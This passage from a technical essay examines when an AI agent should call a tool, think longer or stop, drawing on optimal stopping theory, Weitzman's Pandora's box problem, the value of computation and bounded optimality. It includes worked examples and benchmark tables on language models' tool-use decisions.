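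The myopic rule is optimal in what Ferguson calls monotone problems, at least when the number of stages is limited. In these problems, once stopping is the right choice under the rule, it remains so at every later stage, whatever happens. The house sale is an example if the seller can go back to earlier offers and knows how offers vary. The best offer so far can only rise, so the expected improvement from waiting another day can only fall. The two-bit problem is not monotone, because looking up the first bit raises the value of looking up the second from 0 to 0.5.

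### Pandora's box

Unlike the house seller, who can't choose which offer comes next, an agent can usually choose which tool to call. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In it, Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each contains a prize of unknown size, X, and costs a known amount, c, to open. She can open the boxes in any order, stop at any time, and keep the best prize she has found.

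Weitzman gives each box a reservation value, z, which solves:

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds z, counting a smaller prize as zero. If Pandora already has a prize worth exactly z, opening the box and leaving it closed are equally good. Weitzman proved that she should follow two rules:

- Open the closed box with the highest z next.
- Stop when the best prize so far exceeds the z of every closed box.

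Suppose a box costs 0.1 to open and pays 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The equation becomes 0.1 = 0.5 × (1 − z), so z is 0.8. If Pandora already has a prize of 0.7, opening the box gives her 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.75 on average, so she should open it. If she already has 0.85, opening it gives her 0.825 on average, so she should stop.

The right order can be surprising. In Weitzman's main example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only the better one. Without the delays and interest that he includes, the figures are:

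| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Expected net value on its own | 62.5 | 28 |
| Reservation value | 70 | 140 |

Alpha is cheaper, less risky and worth more on average, so a myopic company would develop it first. But omega has the higher reservation value. If the company starts with alpha, it should go on to develop omega whatever happens, because even alpha's best payoff of 100 is below omega's reservation value of 140. If it starts with omega and succeeds, it can skip alpha. The company ends up with the same technology in either order, but starting with omega saves alpha's cost of 15 a fifth of the time, which raises the expected value from 75 to 78.

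Using the myopic rule, the company would correctly decide to do something but would choose the wrong first step. Similarly, an agent may do well to try an unlikely source first if success there would end the search.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a proof of the result that compares the boxes with free ones. By the definition of z, the cost of opening a box equals the average amount by which its prize exceeds z. Pandora therefore can't expect more than she would get if every box were free but paid at most its z. She reaches this limit by following Weitzman's rules, because any prize above its own box's z is also above every remaining z, so she stops and takes it. In the example, the free alpha box would pay 70 or 55 and the free omega box 140 or 0, and the better of the two prizes averages 78.

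### How tools differ from boxes

Weitzman warned that his rule depends heavily on its assumptions. Tool calls violate most of them. The rule assumes that Pandora knows the costs and the chances of each prize, and that the prizes are independent, so she learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one. She sees exactly what each opened box is worth, can return to any of them, and has to open a box before taking its prize. Only the best prize counts, she cares only about its expected value, and she can open as many boxes as she likes.

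The most important assumption behind Weitzman's rule is that the sources are independent. Suppose two search engines each have a 0.5 chance of finding an answer worth 1, at a cost of 0.1. Each has a z of 0.8, so an agent following the rule would try the second after the first failed. But if both engines search the same pages, they will succeed or fail together, and the second search will be wasted. A result can also make another source more promising, for example by mentioning a database that holds the answer.

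With correlated boxes, the best policy can change the order of search after every result, and it may be impractical to find. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that learn about the correlations from samples, and reports that no efficient method can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best fully adaptive policy. Later work therefore accepts weaker guarantees. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) keeps the simple rule but updates the probabilities and recalculates the reservation values after each box. This limits how badly the search can go but doesn't make it optimal.

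The assumption that only the best prize counts doesn't hold for the case of the two hidden bits, since neither bit is a prize on its own. It fits an agent that collects several complete answers and submits one, but not an agent that has to combine a customer's order with the shop's refund policy.

An agent can also answer without checking, which is like taking a box unopened. If a box costs 0.15 to open and holds a prize of 1 with probability 0.9, opening it is worth 0.75 on average, while taking it unopened is worth 0.90. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that this option can change the order of search and when to stop. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) shows that finding the best policy with this option is computationally hard in general. An agent can still guarantee itself at least half of the best possible expected payoff by either following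 Weitzman's rule or taking the box with the highest average prize unopened, whichever is better.

Finally, agents rarely know how likely each call is to help. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (Belloni, Chen and Wei, 2026) treats language models as boxes. For each request, a company can query several models, pay for each response, and use the one it judges best. It learns how good a response is only after using it, so it has to learn both how to judge responses and when to query each model.

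Belloni and colleagues' method learns the reservation values directly, without estimating the full range of responses each model might give. They prove that its total loss, compared with a company that knew everything in advance, grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so the average loss per request shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes reservation values depend on the request in a particular mathematical form and the models' responses to a given request are independent. Models trained on similar text may well fail on the same requests, which would violate the independence assumption.

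*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies Weitzman's rule to repeated answers from one model. It notes that without some assumption about how the quality of the answers is distributed, no stopping rule can keep its shortfall within a fixed limit.

### Giving a model the probabilities

If an agent doesn't know the relevant probabilities, somebody can estimate them and put them in its instructions. Ding and colleagues call this method Calibrate-Then-Act. The language model still chooses every action, but it no longer has to work out the probabilities itself. They tested it with Qwen3-8B on three tasks, all of which multiply the reward for a right answer by a discount for each call:

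- **Boxes.** One of three boxes contains a prize. The model can check a box, or commit to one and end the game. The supplied probabilities are the true chances for each box.
- **Factual questions.** The model can answer from memory or retrieve a passage first. It is told its estimated chance of being right each way.
- **Data files.** The model has to write code that reads a table from a file, but it doesn't know which character separates the columns, which marks quotations, or whether to skip the first row. It can test each of these or just run its code. The supplied probabilities come from a small program that has learned to guess the format from the file's name.

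The box task differs from Weitzman's problem because exactly one box has a prize, so the boxes aren't independent, and the model can take one unopened. On 100 games, the results were:

| Model | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no step-by-step reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
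| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best possible policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The model needed both the probabilities and the chance to reason with them. We can't infer much about its reasoning from the scores without probabilities, because no player could reliably find the best box without knowing them. The last two rows show that even a small model can plan a few steps ahead when given the probabilities.

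For factual questions, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, was 0.618. The model answered only 22.6% of the test questions correctly from memory, so most of this gap must come from overconfidence. They then used separate questions to measure how often the model was right at each level of stated confidence. Replacing its stated confidence with these measured rates reduced the error to 0.029.

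Estimates can have a low calibration error without separating easy questions from hard ones. An estimate of 22.6% for every question would also be well calibrated, but it wouldn't help the model decide which ones to look up. This may be why supplying the probabilities raised the average reward on this task only slightly.

Ding and colleagues used the data files to compare the method with reinforcement learning. They trained one version of the model with the probabilities and one without, and tested both on 300 new files at four different relative prices for running code:

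| Model | Tests per file | Code runs per file | Right answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Untrained, with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

The models without probabilities always ran at least one test before running any code, even when running code was cheap. The models with probabilities sometimes ran the code first, but less often as running it became more expensive. These models gave slightly fewer right answers but earned more because they spent less.

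The advantage over ordinary training was small. It was statistically significant when running code cost half as much as a test or the same amount, but not when it cost two or four times as much. A fixed policy of running the code first, which also used the probabilities, did about as well as the trained model at every relative cost except the highest.

The estimates also have to be good. When Ding and colleagues corrupted 40% of the predictions, the average reward fell to 0.251, below the 0.259 of the model trained without any probabilities, although they describe the method as robust to imperfect estimates. With confidently wrong predictions, the reward fell to 0.203.

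### A mistake in the stopping rule for the boxes

Ding and colleagues' main text states the best policy for the box task incorrectly. It tells the player to commit if the most likely box has a probability above the discount, γ, and otherwise to check that box. The algorithm and proof in their appendix give a different rule. Write q for the probability of the most likely box and V for the value of the game if that box turns out to be empty. The player should commit if:

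q ≥ γ × [q + (1 − q) × V]

Suppose the boxes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and γ is 0.5. Committing to the first box at once is worth 0.40. If the player checks it and finds it empty, the other two boxes are equally likely, so V is 0.5. Checking first is therefore worth:

0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.35

The player should commit, even though 0.4 is below γ. A player who followed the rule in the main text would check, and lose 0.05 on average.

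The main text's rule treats a check as if it always revealed where the prize is, which would make checking worth γ. This is true when two boxes are left, because an empty box means the prize is in the other one. With three or more, the player may still be unsure after a check, so checking is usually worth less than γ. A player who follows the main text's rule never commits too soon, but sometimes checks when it isn't worthwhile. The difference doesn't affect the 94% result, because Ding and colleagues scored the model against the correct algorithm.

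### When the agent can't consider every plan

With three boxes, a computer can work through every possible game, but the work grows exponentially with the number of steps. Ferguson notes that 20 observations with 10 possible values each are too many for direct backward induction, since they can occur in 10²⁰ sequences. An AI agent also has to choose what to ask, so with 10 possible queries and 10 possible results at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences after only 10 steps.

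Real agents have many more options than that, because a query and its result can each be almost any text. A result may also reveal options that the agent didn't know it had, such as a new database to search. Nobody can list all the possible plans in advance, let alone assign each outcome a probability. Agents therefore need approximations, and each kind has drawbacks.

**Limited lookahead** considers plans up to a fixed number of calls. Looking two calls ahead solves the problem of the two bits, but other tasks need more. Suppose an agent has one attempt at reading a data file with three unknown settings, and its best guess for each is right with probability 0.67. A test reveals one setting and costs 0.20, and a right answer is worth 1:

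| Settings tested | Chance of success | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

An agent that looks one or two tests ahead will run its code without testing anything. It has to look three tests ahead to see that testing every setting is best. Each extra step multiplies the number of plans it has to consider, so Ferguson suggests looking one step ahead until stopping looks better than continuing, and only then looking two steps ahead.

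Another approach is to look far ahead but consider fewer plans. Heckerman and colleagues rank the available tests by their individual value minus cost. If no test is worthwhile alone, they evaluate the top two together, then the top three, and so on, until they find a group that is worth its cost or run out of tests. If they find one, they carry out its first test and repeat the calculation. With 20 tests, they evaluate at most 20 groups instead of about a million. An agent using this method finds the pair of bits, but it can also waste a call. If a useless tool costs only 0.05, it ranks above both bits, and the agent calls it first because the group of three is worth its total cost.

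**Learned continuation values** replace the search with a prediction of how much the agent can still gain by continuing. Belloni and colleagues' reservation values are one example, and Feng and colleagues use a similar prediction to choose a set of tools in advance. These predictions are quick to use and can account for calls many steps ahead, but their accuracy depends on the records they are learned from. If earlier agents always stopped after one lookup, their records will contain no case in which a second one helped. A developer may need to make some agents continue beyond their normal stopping point to learn whether further calls help.

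**Heuristic scores** take even less computation. An agent might continue until its confidence reaches 0.90, or until a separate model rates its answer as reliable. With the two bits, this works better than the myopic rule, because an agent that is 50% confident will look up both. But like any test of need, it would also keep the agent going when the tools were useless. The developer then has to limit the number of calls, which can cut off a useful series just before it produces a benefit.

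## Thinking longer or calling a tool

Planning several calls ahead takes computing time, which costs money just as the calls do. Standard expected utility theory leaves this cost out because it assumes that an agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. The theory therefore wrongly implies that a calculator is useless to an agent.

### Why a perfect reasoner needs no calculator

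Suppose an agent has to square 4,834,314,033,913, the multiplication that Wu and colleagues gave their models, and can use a calculator for a small fee. Under the rules of probability, every logical truth has a probability of 1, and the correct product follows from the rules of arithmetic. An agent that obeys the rules of probability is therefore already certain of the product. The calculator's result can't change its answer, so the call's value of information is zero.

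Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent would gain nothing from thinking longer or from calling a tool that only computes, such as a code interpreter, but it could still gain from a tool that supplies new facts, such as a weather lookup.

Savage himself pointed out in 1967 that someone who has to bet on a distant digit of π can comply with expected utility theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

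According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, it is controversial how far such limits should shape theories of rationality. One could defend omniscience as an ideal that real agents should approach as closely as they can, and it is a reasonable standard for judging the final answer. But it is a poor guide to whether to call a tool, because an agent that copied the ideal reasoner's choices would turn down the calculator and then get the product wrong.

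### Treating computation as an action

The usual remedy is to treat each computation as an action with a cost and an uncertain result. The agent can then be unsure of the product before it calls the calculator. It needs a probability for what the calculator will display and an estimate of how much that would improve its answer. I. J. Good, who proved that free information never lowers expected utility, also proposed treating computation this way. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) reports his distinction between Type I rationality, which ignores the cost of inference, and Type II rationality, which includes it.

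Horvitz and colleagues give the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator at once. If she isn't, the ventilator exposes her to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. A program can calculate the probability of respiratory failure from a medical model with 37 variables, but she may get worse while it runs.

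The evidence and the model already determine the probability that the program will eventually calculate. Horvitz and colleagues nevertheless let the program be uncertain about it, just as it might be uncertain about a test result. They define the expected value of computation for a further time t as:

EVC(t) = Σ_b′ P(b′ | t) × maxₐ U(a, b′, t) − maxₐ U(a, b)

Here b is the program's current belief, b′ is a belief it might hold after computing for time t, and U is the expected utility of an option under that belief, including any harm from the delay. The program should stop and recommend a treatment once no amount of further computation has positive value.

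A full calculation took almost half an hour on a computer of the time, with 144 subproblems at about 12 seconds each. The program kept an upper and a lower bound on the answer, and the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. Suppose the bounds show after 72 seconds that the probability of failure is between 0.40 and 0.65, and doctors should use the ventilator whenever that probability is above 0.30. The remaining 27 minutes of computing can't change the decision, so they have no value, even ignoring the risk to the patient from waiting.

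If the delay costs the same whatever the patient's condition, the program can subtract it separately. This gives the value of computation, a term that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used in 1991. For a single computation c, followed by an immediate choice, it is:

VOC(c) = Σ_b′ P(b′ | c) × maxₐ U(a, b′) − maxₐ U(a, b) − cost(c)

The first two terms have the same form as the value of information, so the formula applies to a tool call as well as to a step of thinking. An agent can use it to compare the two.

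The agent that is 70% sure of A can call the 85% accurate tool at a cost of 0.05, or think for longer at a cost of 0.02. Half the time, thinking raises its confidence in A to 0.95, and the other half it lowers it to 0.45, which makes B the better answer with a probability of 0.55. Thinking and then answering is therefore right 75% of the time, so the value of computation is 0.75 − 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.03. The same calculation for the tool gives 0.85 − 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.10.

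An agent that can take only one step should call the tool. If it can take both, and the tool's mistakes are independent of its own, it has better plans:

| Plan | Chance of being right | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Think, then answer | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Call, then answer | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Call, then think if the tool reports B | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.843 |
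| Think, then call if confidence is only 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.855 |

The best plan starts with thinking, even though thinking is worth less than the call as a single step, because thinking costs less and makes the call unnecessary half the time. An agent using the myopic rule would call first and end up with 0.843.

### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) treats this kind of planning as a sequential decision problem. The agent's state is the list of results from its computations so far. At each step, the agent can run another computation, which adds a result to the list and subtracts c from its utility, or stop and take the option that now looks best. The best policy maximizes the expected utility of the final choice minus c for each computation.

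Under the best policy, the average number of computations is provably at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the utility lost per computation. In the example, perfect information is worth 0.30 and each step of thinking lowers utility by 0.02, so the agent should take at most 15 steps on average.

A single decision can still take much longer. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with each rate equally likely. The agent can simulate the second option, and if the cost per simulation is suitable, it should continue until successes and failures differ by two. From a tie, the chance of being tied again two simulations later is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give it as 1/3). About one decision in 3,000 will therefore still be tied after 20 simulations. By then the agent may have spent more than the decision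 was worth, but it can't recover that cost, and the next simulation is as valuable as the first.

An agent also cannot, in general, find the best computation by giving each one a fixed score and running the one with the highest. In another of their examples, the first option is worth 1.5 or −1.5 and the second 1.75 or 0.25, with equal probability. Examining either option costs 0.2, and the agent can instead take a fallback of known value. If the fallback is worth 0, the agent should examine the first option first, which gives an expected value of 1.05 after costs, compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If the fallback is worth 1, it should start with the second, which gives 1.20 compared with 1.14. Weitzman's fixed order for Pandora's boxes fails here because the agent can choose an option without examining it.

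Game-playing programs gave early evidence that these calculations can be useful. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used the myopic rule to choose search steps. Their Othello program soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions. For Go on a small board, Hay and colleagues used estimates of the value of information to choose which games to simulate from the current position. With 10,000 simulations per move, their program won 64% of its games against a version that used the usual selection method.

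Solving the full problem exactly usually takes too much computation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) approximates the solution using quantities that are easier to calculate. The benefit of continuing to think is normally at least the value of the next step alone and at most the value of perfect information. The method learns a weighted average of such quantities and subtracts a learned multiple of the cost. In tests with two to five options, it earned 0.654 on average, against 0.660 for the best possible policy, 0.60 for the myopic rule and 0.20 for thinking as long as possible.

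They also tested it on a simulated emergency. A manager has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and one computer for simulating the damage. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that is badly hit costs 20, so the manager should evacuate when the probability of severe damage is above 0.05. That probability starts at 0.10. A simulation that shows no severe damage lowers it to 0.05, where evacuating and staying are equally good, so one simulation alone has no value. A second such result lowers it to 0.033, so the manager can leave people at home and save, on average, a third of the cost of an evacuation. The chance of two such results is 0.855, so the pair of simulations is worth 0.285. Under the myopic rule, the manager would evacuate every city without simulating anything.

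### Teaching a language model when to think

A language model thinks by writing intermediate text before its answer, and each token costs money. In an early application of the value of computation to these models, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, scored each piece of reasoning as:

log P(right answer | question and reasoning) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × number of tokens

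They had two small Llama models write four pieces of reasoning for each training question, kept those with above-average scores, and trained the models on them. The comparison method, STaR, also trains a model on its own successful reasoning but ignores length. Averaged over tests of science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, the results were:

| Model | Method | Accuracy (rescaled) | Tokens of reasoning |
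|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Answer at once | 33.5% | 0 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Charge for tokens | 50.1% | 171 |
| 8 billion parameters | Answer at once | 45.8% | 0 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Charge for tokens | 63.5% | 146 |

The penalty reduced the amount of reasoning by 23% to 32% without lowering accuracy. It is less clear whether it taught the models to choose when to think. The smaller model wrote half as much on questions it could answer immediately as on the others (72 tokens against 145), a bigger difference than under STaR. The larger model wrote 36% less on the easier questions than on the others, the same difference as under STaR, so it had mostly learned to write less on all questions.

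The score also differs from the gain in the calling rule. The score uses logarithms, so raising the chance of a right answer from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.90, even though the second improvement would benefit a user 45 times as much. De Sabbata and colleagues left tools for later work and noted that the score would then have to include the cost of calls.

Longer thinking may also help little once a model has started badly. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite a finding that models that commit early to a poor approach rarely recover, and that this lowers performance by almost 20%. They propose that models assess a task before starting it, but they haven't tested this.

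### Paying for an estimate

So far, the agent has known how much each step was likely to help. Finding this out can cost more than a short piece of thinking. Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, study a program called a router, which sends each question to one of several models or tools. For every option, the router has a free estimate of the reward, averaged from the three most similar past questions. It can pay for a better one, in three experiments:

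- **Mathematics.** The router chooses between a cheap and an expensive model. The better estimate comes from reading the first 20 tokens of a model's reasoning, at about six times the real cost of the basic estimate.
- **Factual questions.** The options are a model without search, one that searches Wikipedia and one that searches medical papers. The better estimate for a search option requires running the search, at over 7,000 times the basic cost.
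- **Open models.** There are more than 100 models to choose from. The better estimate comes from a trained language model that reads only the question.

In the last experiment, the estimator uses only information already in the question, so the router is requesting only computation. A logically omniscient router would have no reason to request the estimate because it would already know the result. Fisch and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the result of a resource-intensive computation as unknown until the router obtains it, even if the question fully determines that result.

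The router treats each option as one of Pandora's boxes, and opening a box means buying the better estimate. It can also choose an unopened box. It predicts the better estimates from the free ones, calculates a reservation value for each box, and updates these values after each purchase because the models tend to succeed and fail together. Fisch and colleagues measured the shortfall from the hindsight optimum plus the price of the estimates, averaged over a range of prices. Lower is better:

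| Experiment | Never buy | Always buy | Pandora's router | Estimates bought per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.117 | 0.128 | 0.105 | 0.58 |
| Factual questions | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.118 | 1.40 |
| Open models | 0.393 | 2.356 | 0.386 | 3.71 |

With over 100 models, buying every estimate was far worse than buying none. Much of the router's advantage came from buying the right number of estimates. A simpler method, which bought the same total number but only for the options closest to the leader, scored 0.105, 0.128 and 0.389, but it relied on the router to set that number. When estimates were expensive, buying none sometimes did slightly better than the router.

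Learning more about a call's net gain is most valuable when the choice is close. Suppose an agent's uncertainty about the net gain follows a bell curve centered on its estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the estimate is zero, learning the true net gain before deciding is worth about 0.040. That value falls to 0.008 if the estimate is 0.10 in either direction, and to less than 0.001 at 0.20. If finding out reduces utility by 0.005, the agent should do it in the first two cases and follow its estimate in the third.

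### The regress

Fisch and colleagues charge the router for each estimate, but not for working out whether to buy it. They leave that out because it takes little computing compared with the estimates themselves. Somebody could ask how the router knows that working it out is worthwhile, and the question leads to an old objection:

1. An agent should call a tool only if the gain exceeds the cost.
2. Estimating the gain takes effort, so the agent should first decide whether to estimate it.
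3. That decision takes effort too, so the agent should first decide whether to make it, and so on without end.
4. If a choice is rational only when the agent has first made a rational decision about how to choose, no finite agent can choose rationally.

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) treats this regress as a general problem for theories of rational choice that account for the mind's limits.

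The objection is mainly that no agent can complete infinitely many steps, and that deciding at higher levels needn't cost less than at lower ones. The total cost could still be small. If deciding at each level cost a tenth as much as at the level below, starting from 0.05, infinitely many levels would cost less than 0.056 in total.

The fourth step is the weakest, because an agent can choose well without showing that its method was the best. Often the agent can also limit how much it loses by not deliberating further. In the example above, an agent that always buys the estimate for 0.005 loses at most 0.005 on any question, compared with buying only when it should. Spending more than 0.005 on deciding whether to buy would therefore be a mistake. An agent with a default like this can ignore the higher levels and lose little, but it has no such guarantee when every estimate uses a lot of resources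 and the stakes are high.

### Four ways to stop

**Satisficing** means searching until an option is good enough and then taking it. Herbert Simon proposed it in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that he wanted an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power real organisms have. An agent that tries the cheapest step first and accepts any answer with a probability of at least 0.80 would carry out the best plan in the earlier table without calculating the value of anything. It would think, answer if its confidence reached 0.95, and otherwise call the tool.

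With a fixed threshold like 0.80, the agent doesn't respond to changes in price. Someone could recalculate the threshold for each new price, but that calculation restarts the regress. Simon's answer was that people adjust their standards with experience, raising them when good options are easy to find and lowering them when they aren't. This avoids the regress but doesn't guarantee that they settle on the right standard.

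In 1991, the economist Barton Lipman accepted the infinite series of decisions about how to decide and asked whether it converges. He modelled an agent that is uncertain which option is best, which method of choosing an option is best, which way of choosing that method is best, and so on. Under certain conditions, the series has a limit, or fixed point, beyond which another level changes nothing, so the agent's choice can be optimal by its own standards at every level.

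This answers the charge that the idea of an optimal choice is incoherent when thinking is costly. It doesn't give the agent a procedure to follow, because no agent reaches the limit by working through the levels one at a time. The agent's view of its own options can also be mistaken, so a choice that is optimal given that view may still be poor.

*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) divides the total time for a task into planning how to solve it, carrying out the solution, and deciding how to split the time between the two. Horvitz and Breese derive a formula for the split in advance, so the agent only has to put in a few numbers, which takes a small, constant amount of time.

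The simplest model leaves out planning. The value of the solution after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), and each second reduces the agent's utility by c. The agent should therefore work for ln(k/c)/k seconds. With k at 0.1 and c at 0.04, this is 9.2 seconds. Doubling c to 0.08 reduces it to 2.2 seconds.

Planning raises k. Suppose each second of planning adds 0.05 to k, and the agent needs a solution worth 0.90. Without planning, the agent takes 23.0 seconds. The fastest split is 4.8 seconds of planning and 6.8 of execution, which takes about half as long in total. An agent that planned for 15 seconds would still need 2.7 seconds to execute, and would lose most of the time saved.

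The regress stops here because somebody has already derived the formula. But to use it, the agent has to rely on a simple model of how its work progresses, with known values for k and c. Russell notes that Horvitz and Breese's observation applies when the basic task is so restricted that the agent can solve the higher-level problem in constant time. An agent searching the web rarely has a smooth curve to put into the formula, because it may read twenty useless pages before finding one that answers the question.

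Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard, bounded optimality, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine has a higher expected utility in the same environment. The standard applies to the whole program, including any time it spends choosing how to decide, so the agent doesn't have to justify each level of thinking while it runs.

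Suppose half of an agent's questions are like the one in the earlier table. On the other half, which are easier, the agent starts out 95% sure and neither thinking nor calling the tool helps. One program always thinks first and calls the tool if the agent is still unsure. It scores 0.855 on the harder questions and 0.93 on the easier ones, for an average of 0.8925. Another program first checks which kind of question it has and skips the thinking on the easier ones. It averages 0.9025 minus the utility lost to the check, so it is better only if that loss is less than 0.01.

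Russell and Subramanian show that designers can construct provably bounded optimal programs for a restricted class of agents. For harder cases, they define a weaker standard: a program only has to do as well as any other once its machine is made faster by some constant factor. Nobody has proved that a language model with open-ended tools meets either standard. Training a model with a penalty for using tokens is an informal search for a better program, and so is learning the weights in Callaway and colleagues' method. In the tornado test, their program took a few milliseconds to choose a simulation, while running the simulation took at least 15 minutes. They didn't count training time.

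Bounded optimality therefore leaves the work of deciding how to decide to the agent's designer, who does it once and can reuse the result across many tasks. The designer has to stop searching for better programs at some point, without proof that it is the right time to stop. The designer also has to know what mixture of questions the agent will face, because the best program for one mixture may be poor for another. In the example, the check is worth up to 0.01 when half the questions are easy, but only 0.002 when a tenth of them are. Even the best program will sometimes make a tool call that a little more thinking would have shown to be useless.

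## Whether models can judge when a call will help

The best program for an agent depends partly on how well its language model can tell useful calls from useless ones.

### Seven models with and without a tool

Wu and colleagues tested seven models with a web search engine on three tasks and a calculator on three others:

- **Paragraphs:** describing 500 people, places and other subjects mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations.
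- **User questions:** answering 500 factual questions from the same conversations.
- **Short facts:** answering 314 simple questions from a public benchmark.
- **Word problems:** solving 1,319 school arithmetic problems with large numbers.
- **Products:** multiplying two to seven numbers together, 1,000 times.
- **Squares:** squaring 1,000 numbers of up to 40 digits.

Each model did every task without the tool, with the tool compulsory, and with a free choice. The hindsight optimum takes the better of the first two scores for each task. For the paragraphs, another model, GPT-4o, checked the factual claims online and judged which were correct. The table also includes an estimate of what each model would have scored by making the same number of searches on randomly chosen subjects:

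| Model | Never search | Always search | Own decision (share searched) | Same number at random | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
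| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 |

No model scored higher when it chose whether to search than when it always searched. But searches cost money, and GPT-OSS got about 70% of the available improvement with 30% of the searches. It clearly did better than random choice, so it had some ability to pick the right subjects to search. GPT-5.5 showed no such ability here, though it had little to gain, since always searching raised its score by only 0.01.

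The other five tasks gave the following results. Each cell shows the score without the tool, with the tool compulsory, by the model's own decision, and at the hindsight optimum:

| Model | User questions | Short facts | Word problems | Products | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | .53 / .45 / .57 / .66 | .38 / .76 / .76 / .79 | .66 / .64 / .65 / .70 | .90 / 1 / 1 / 1 | .11 / 1 / .99 / 1 |
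| Qwen3-30B-A3B | .64 / .64 / .64 / .79 | .20 / .62 / .62 / .66 | .62 / .57 / .61 / .70 | .42 / 1 / 1 / 1 | .01 / 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | .54 / .61 / .61 / .72 | .31 / .74 / .74 / .77 | .60 / .56 / .59 / .66 | .78 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 0 / .95 / .95 / .95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .53 / .54 / .55 / .68 | .17 / .65 / .65 / .68 | .18 / .02 / .02 / .19 | .17 / 0 / 0 / .17 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | .56 / .60 / .56 / .74 | .30 / .69 / .69 / .73 | .52 / .28 / .51 / .57 | .31 / .29 / .29 / .43 | 0 / .66 / .35 / .66 |
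| Gemma 3 27B | .54 / .63 / .62 / .74 | .44 / .69 / .69 / .76 | .59 / .55 / .56 / .67 | .42 / 1 / 1 / 1 | .01 / 1 / 1 / 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | .85 / .87 / .87 / .94 | .65 / .57 / .66 / .76 | .72 / .75 / .73 / .76 | .99 / 1 / 1 / 1 | .81 / 1 / 1 / 1 |

The model's own decisions beat both fixed policies in only three of the 42 combinations of model and task. The clearest case is GPT-OSS on the user questions. Always searching lowered its score from 0.53 to 0.45, but it scored 0.57 when it decided for itself and searched for 38% of the questions.

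All six open models did worse on the word problems with the calculator, yet Gemma used it for 94% of the problems and Llama for 97%. Llama also used it for every multiplication problem and got none right, compared with 17% without it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's frequent failure to integrate the calculator.

### When searching made answers worse

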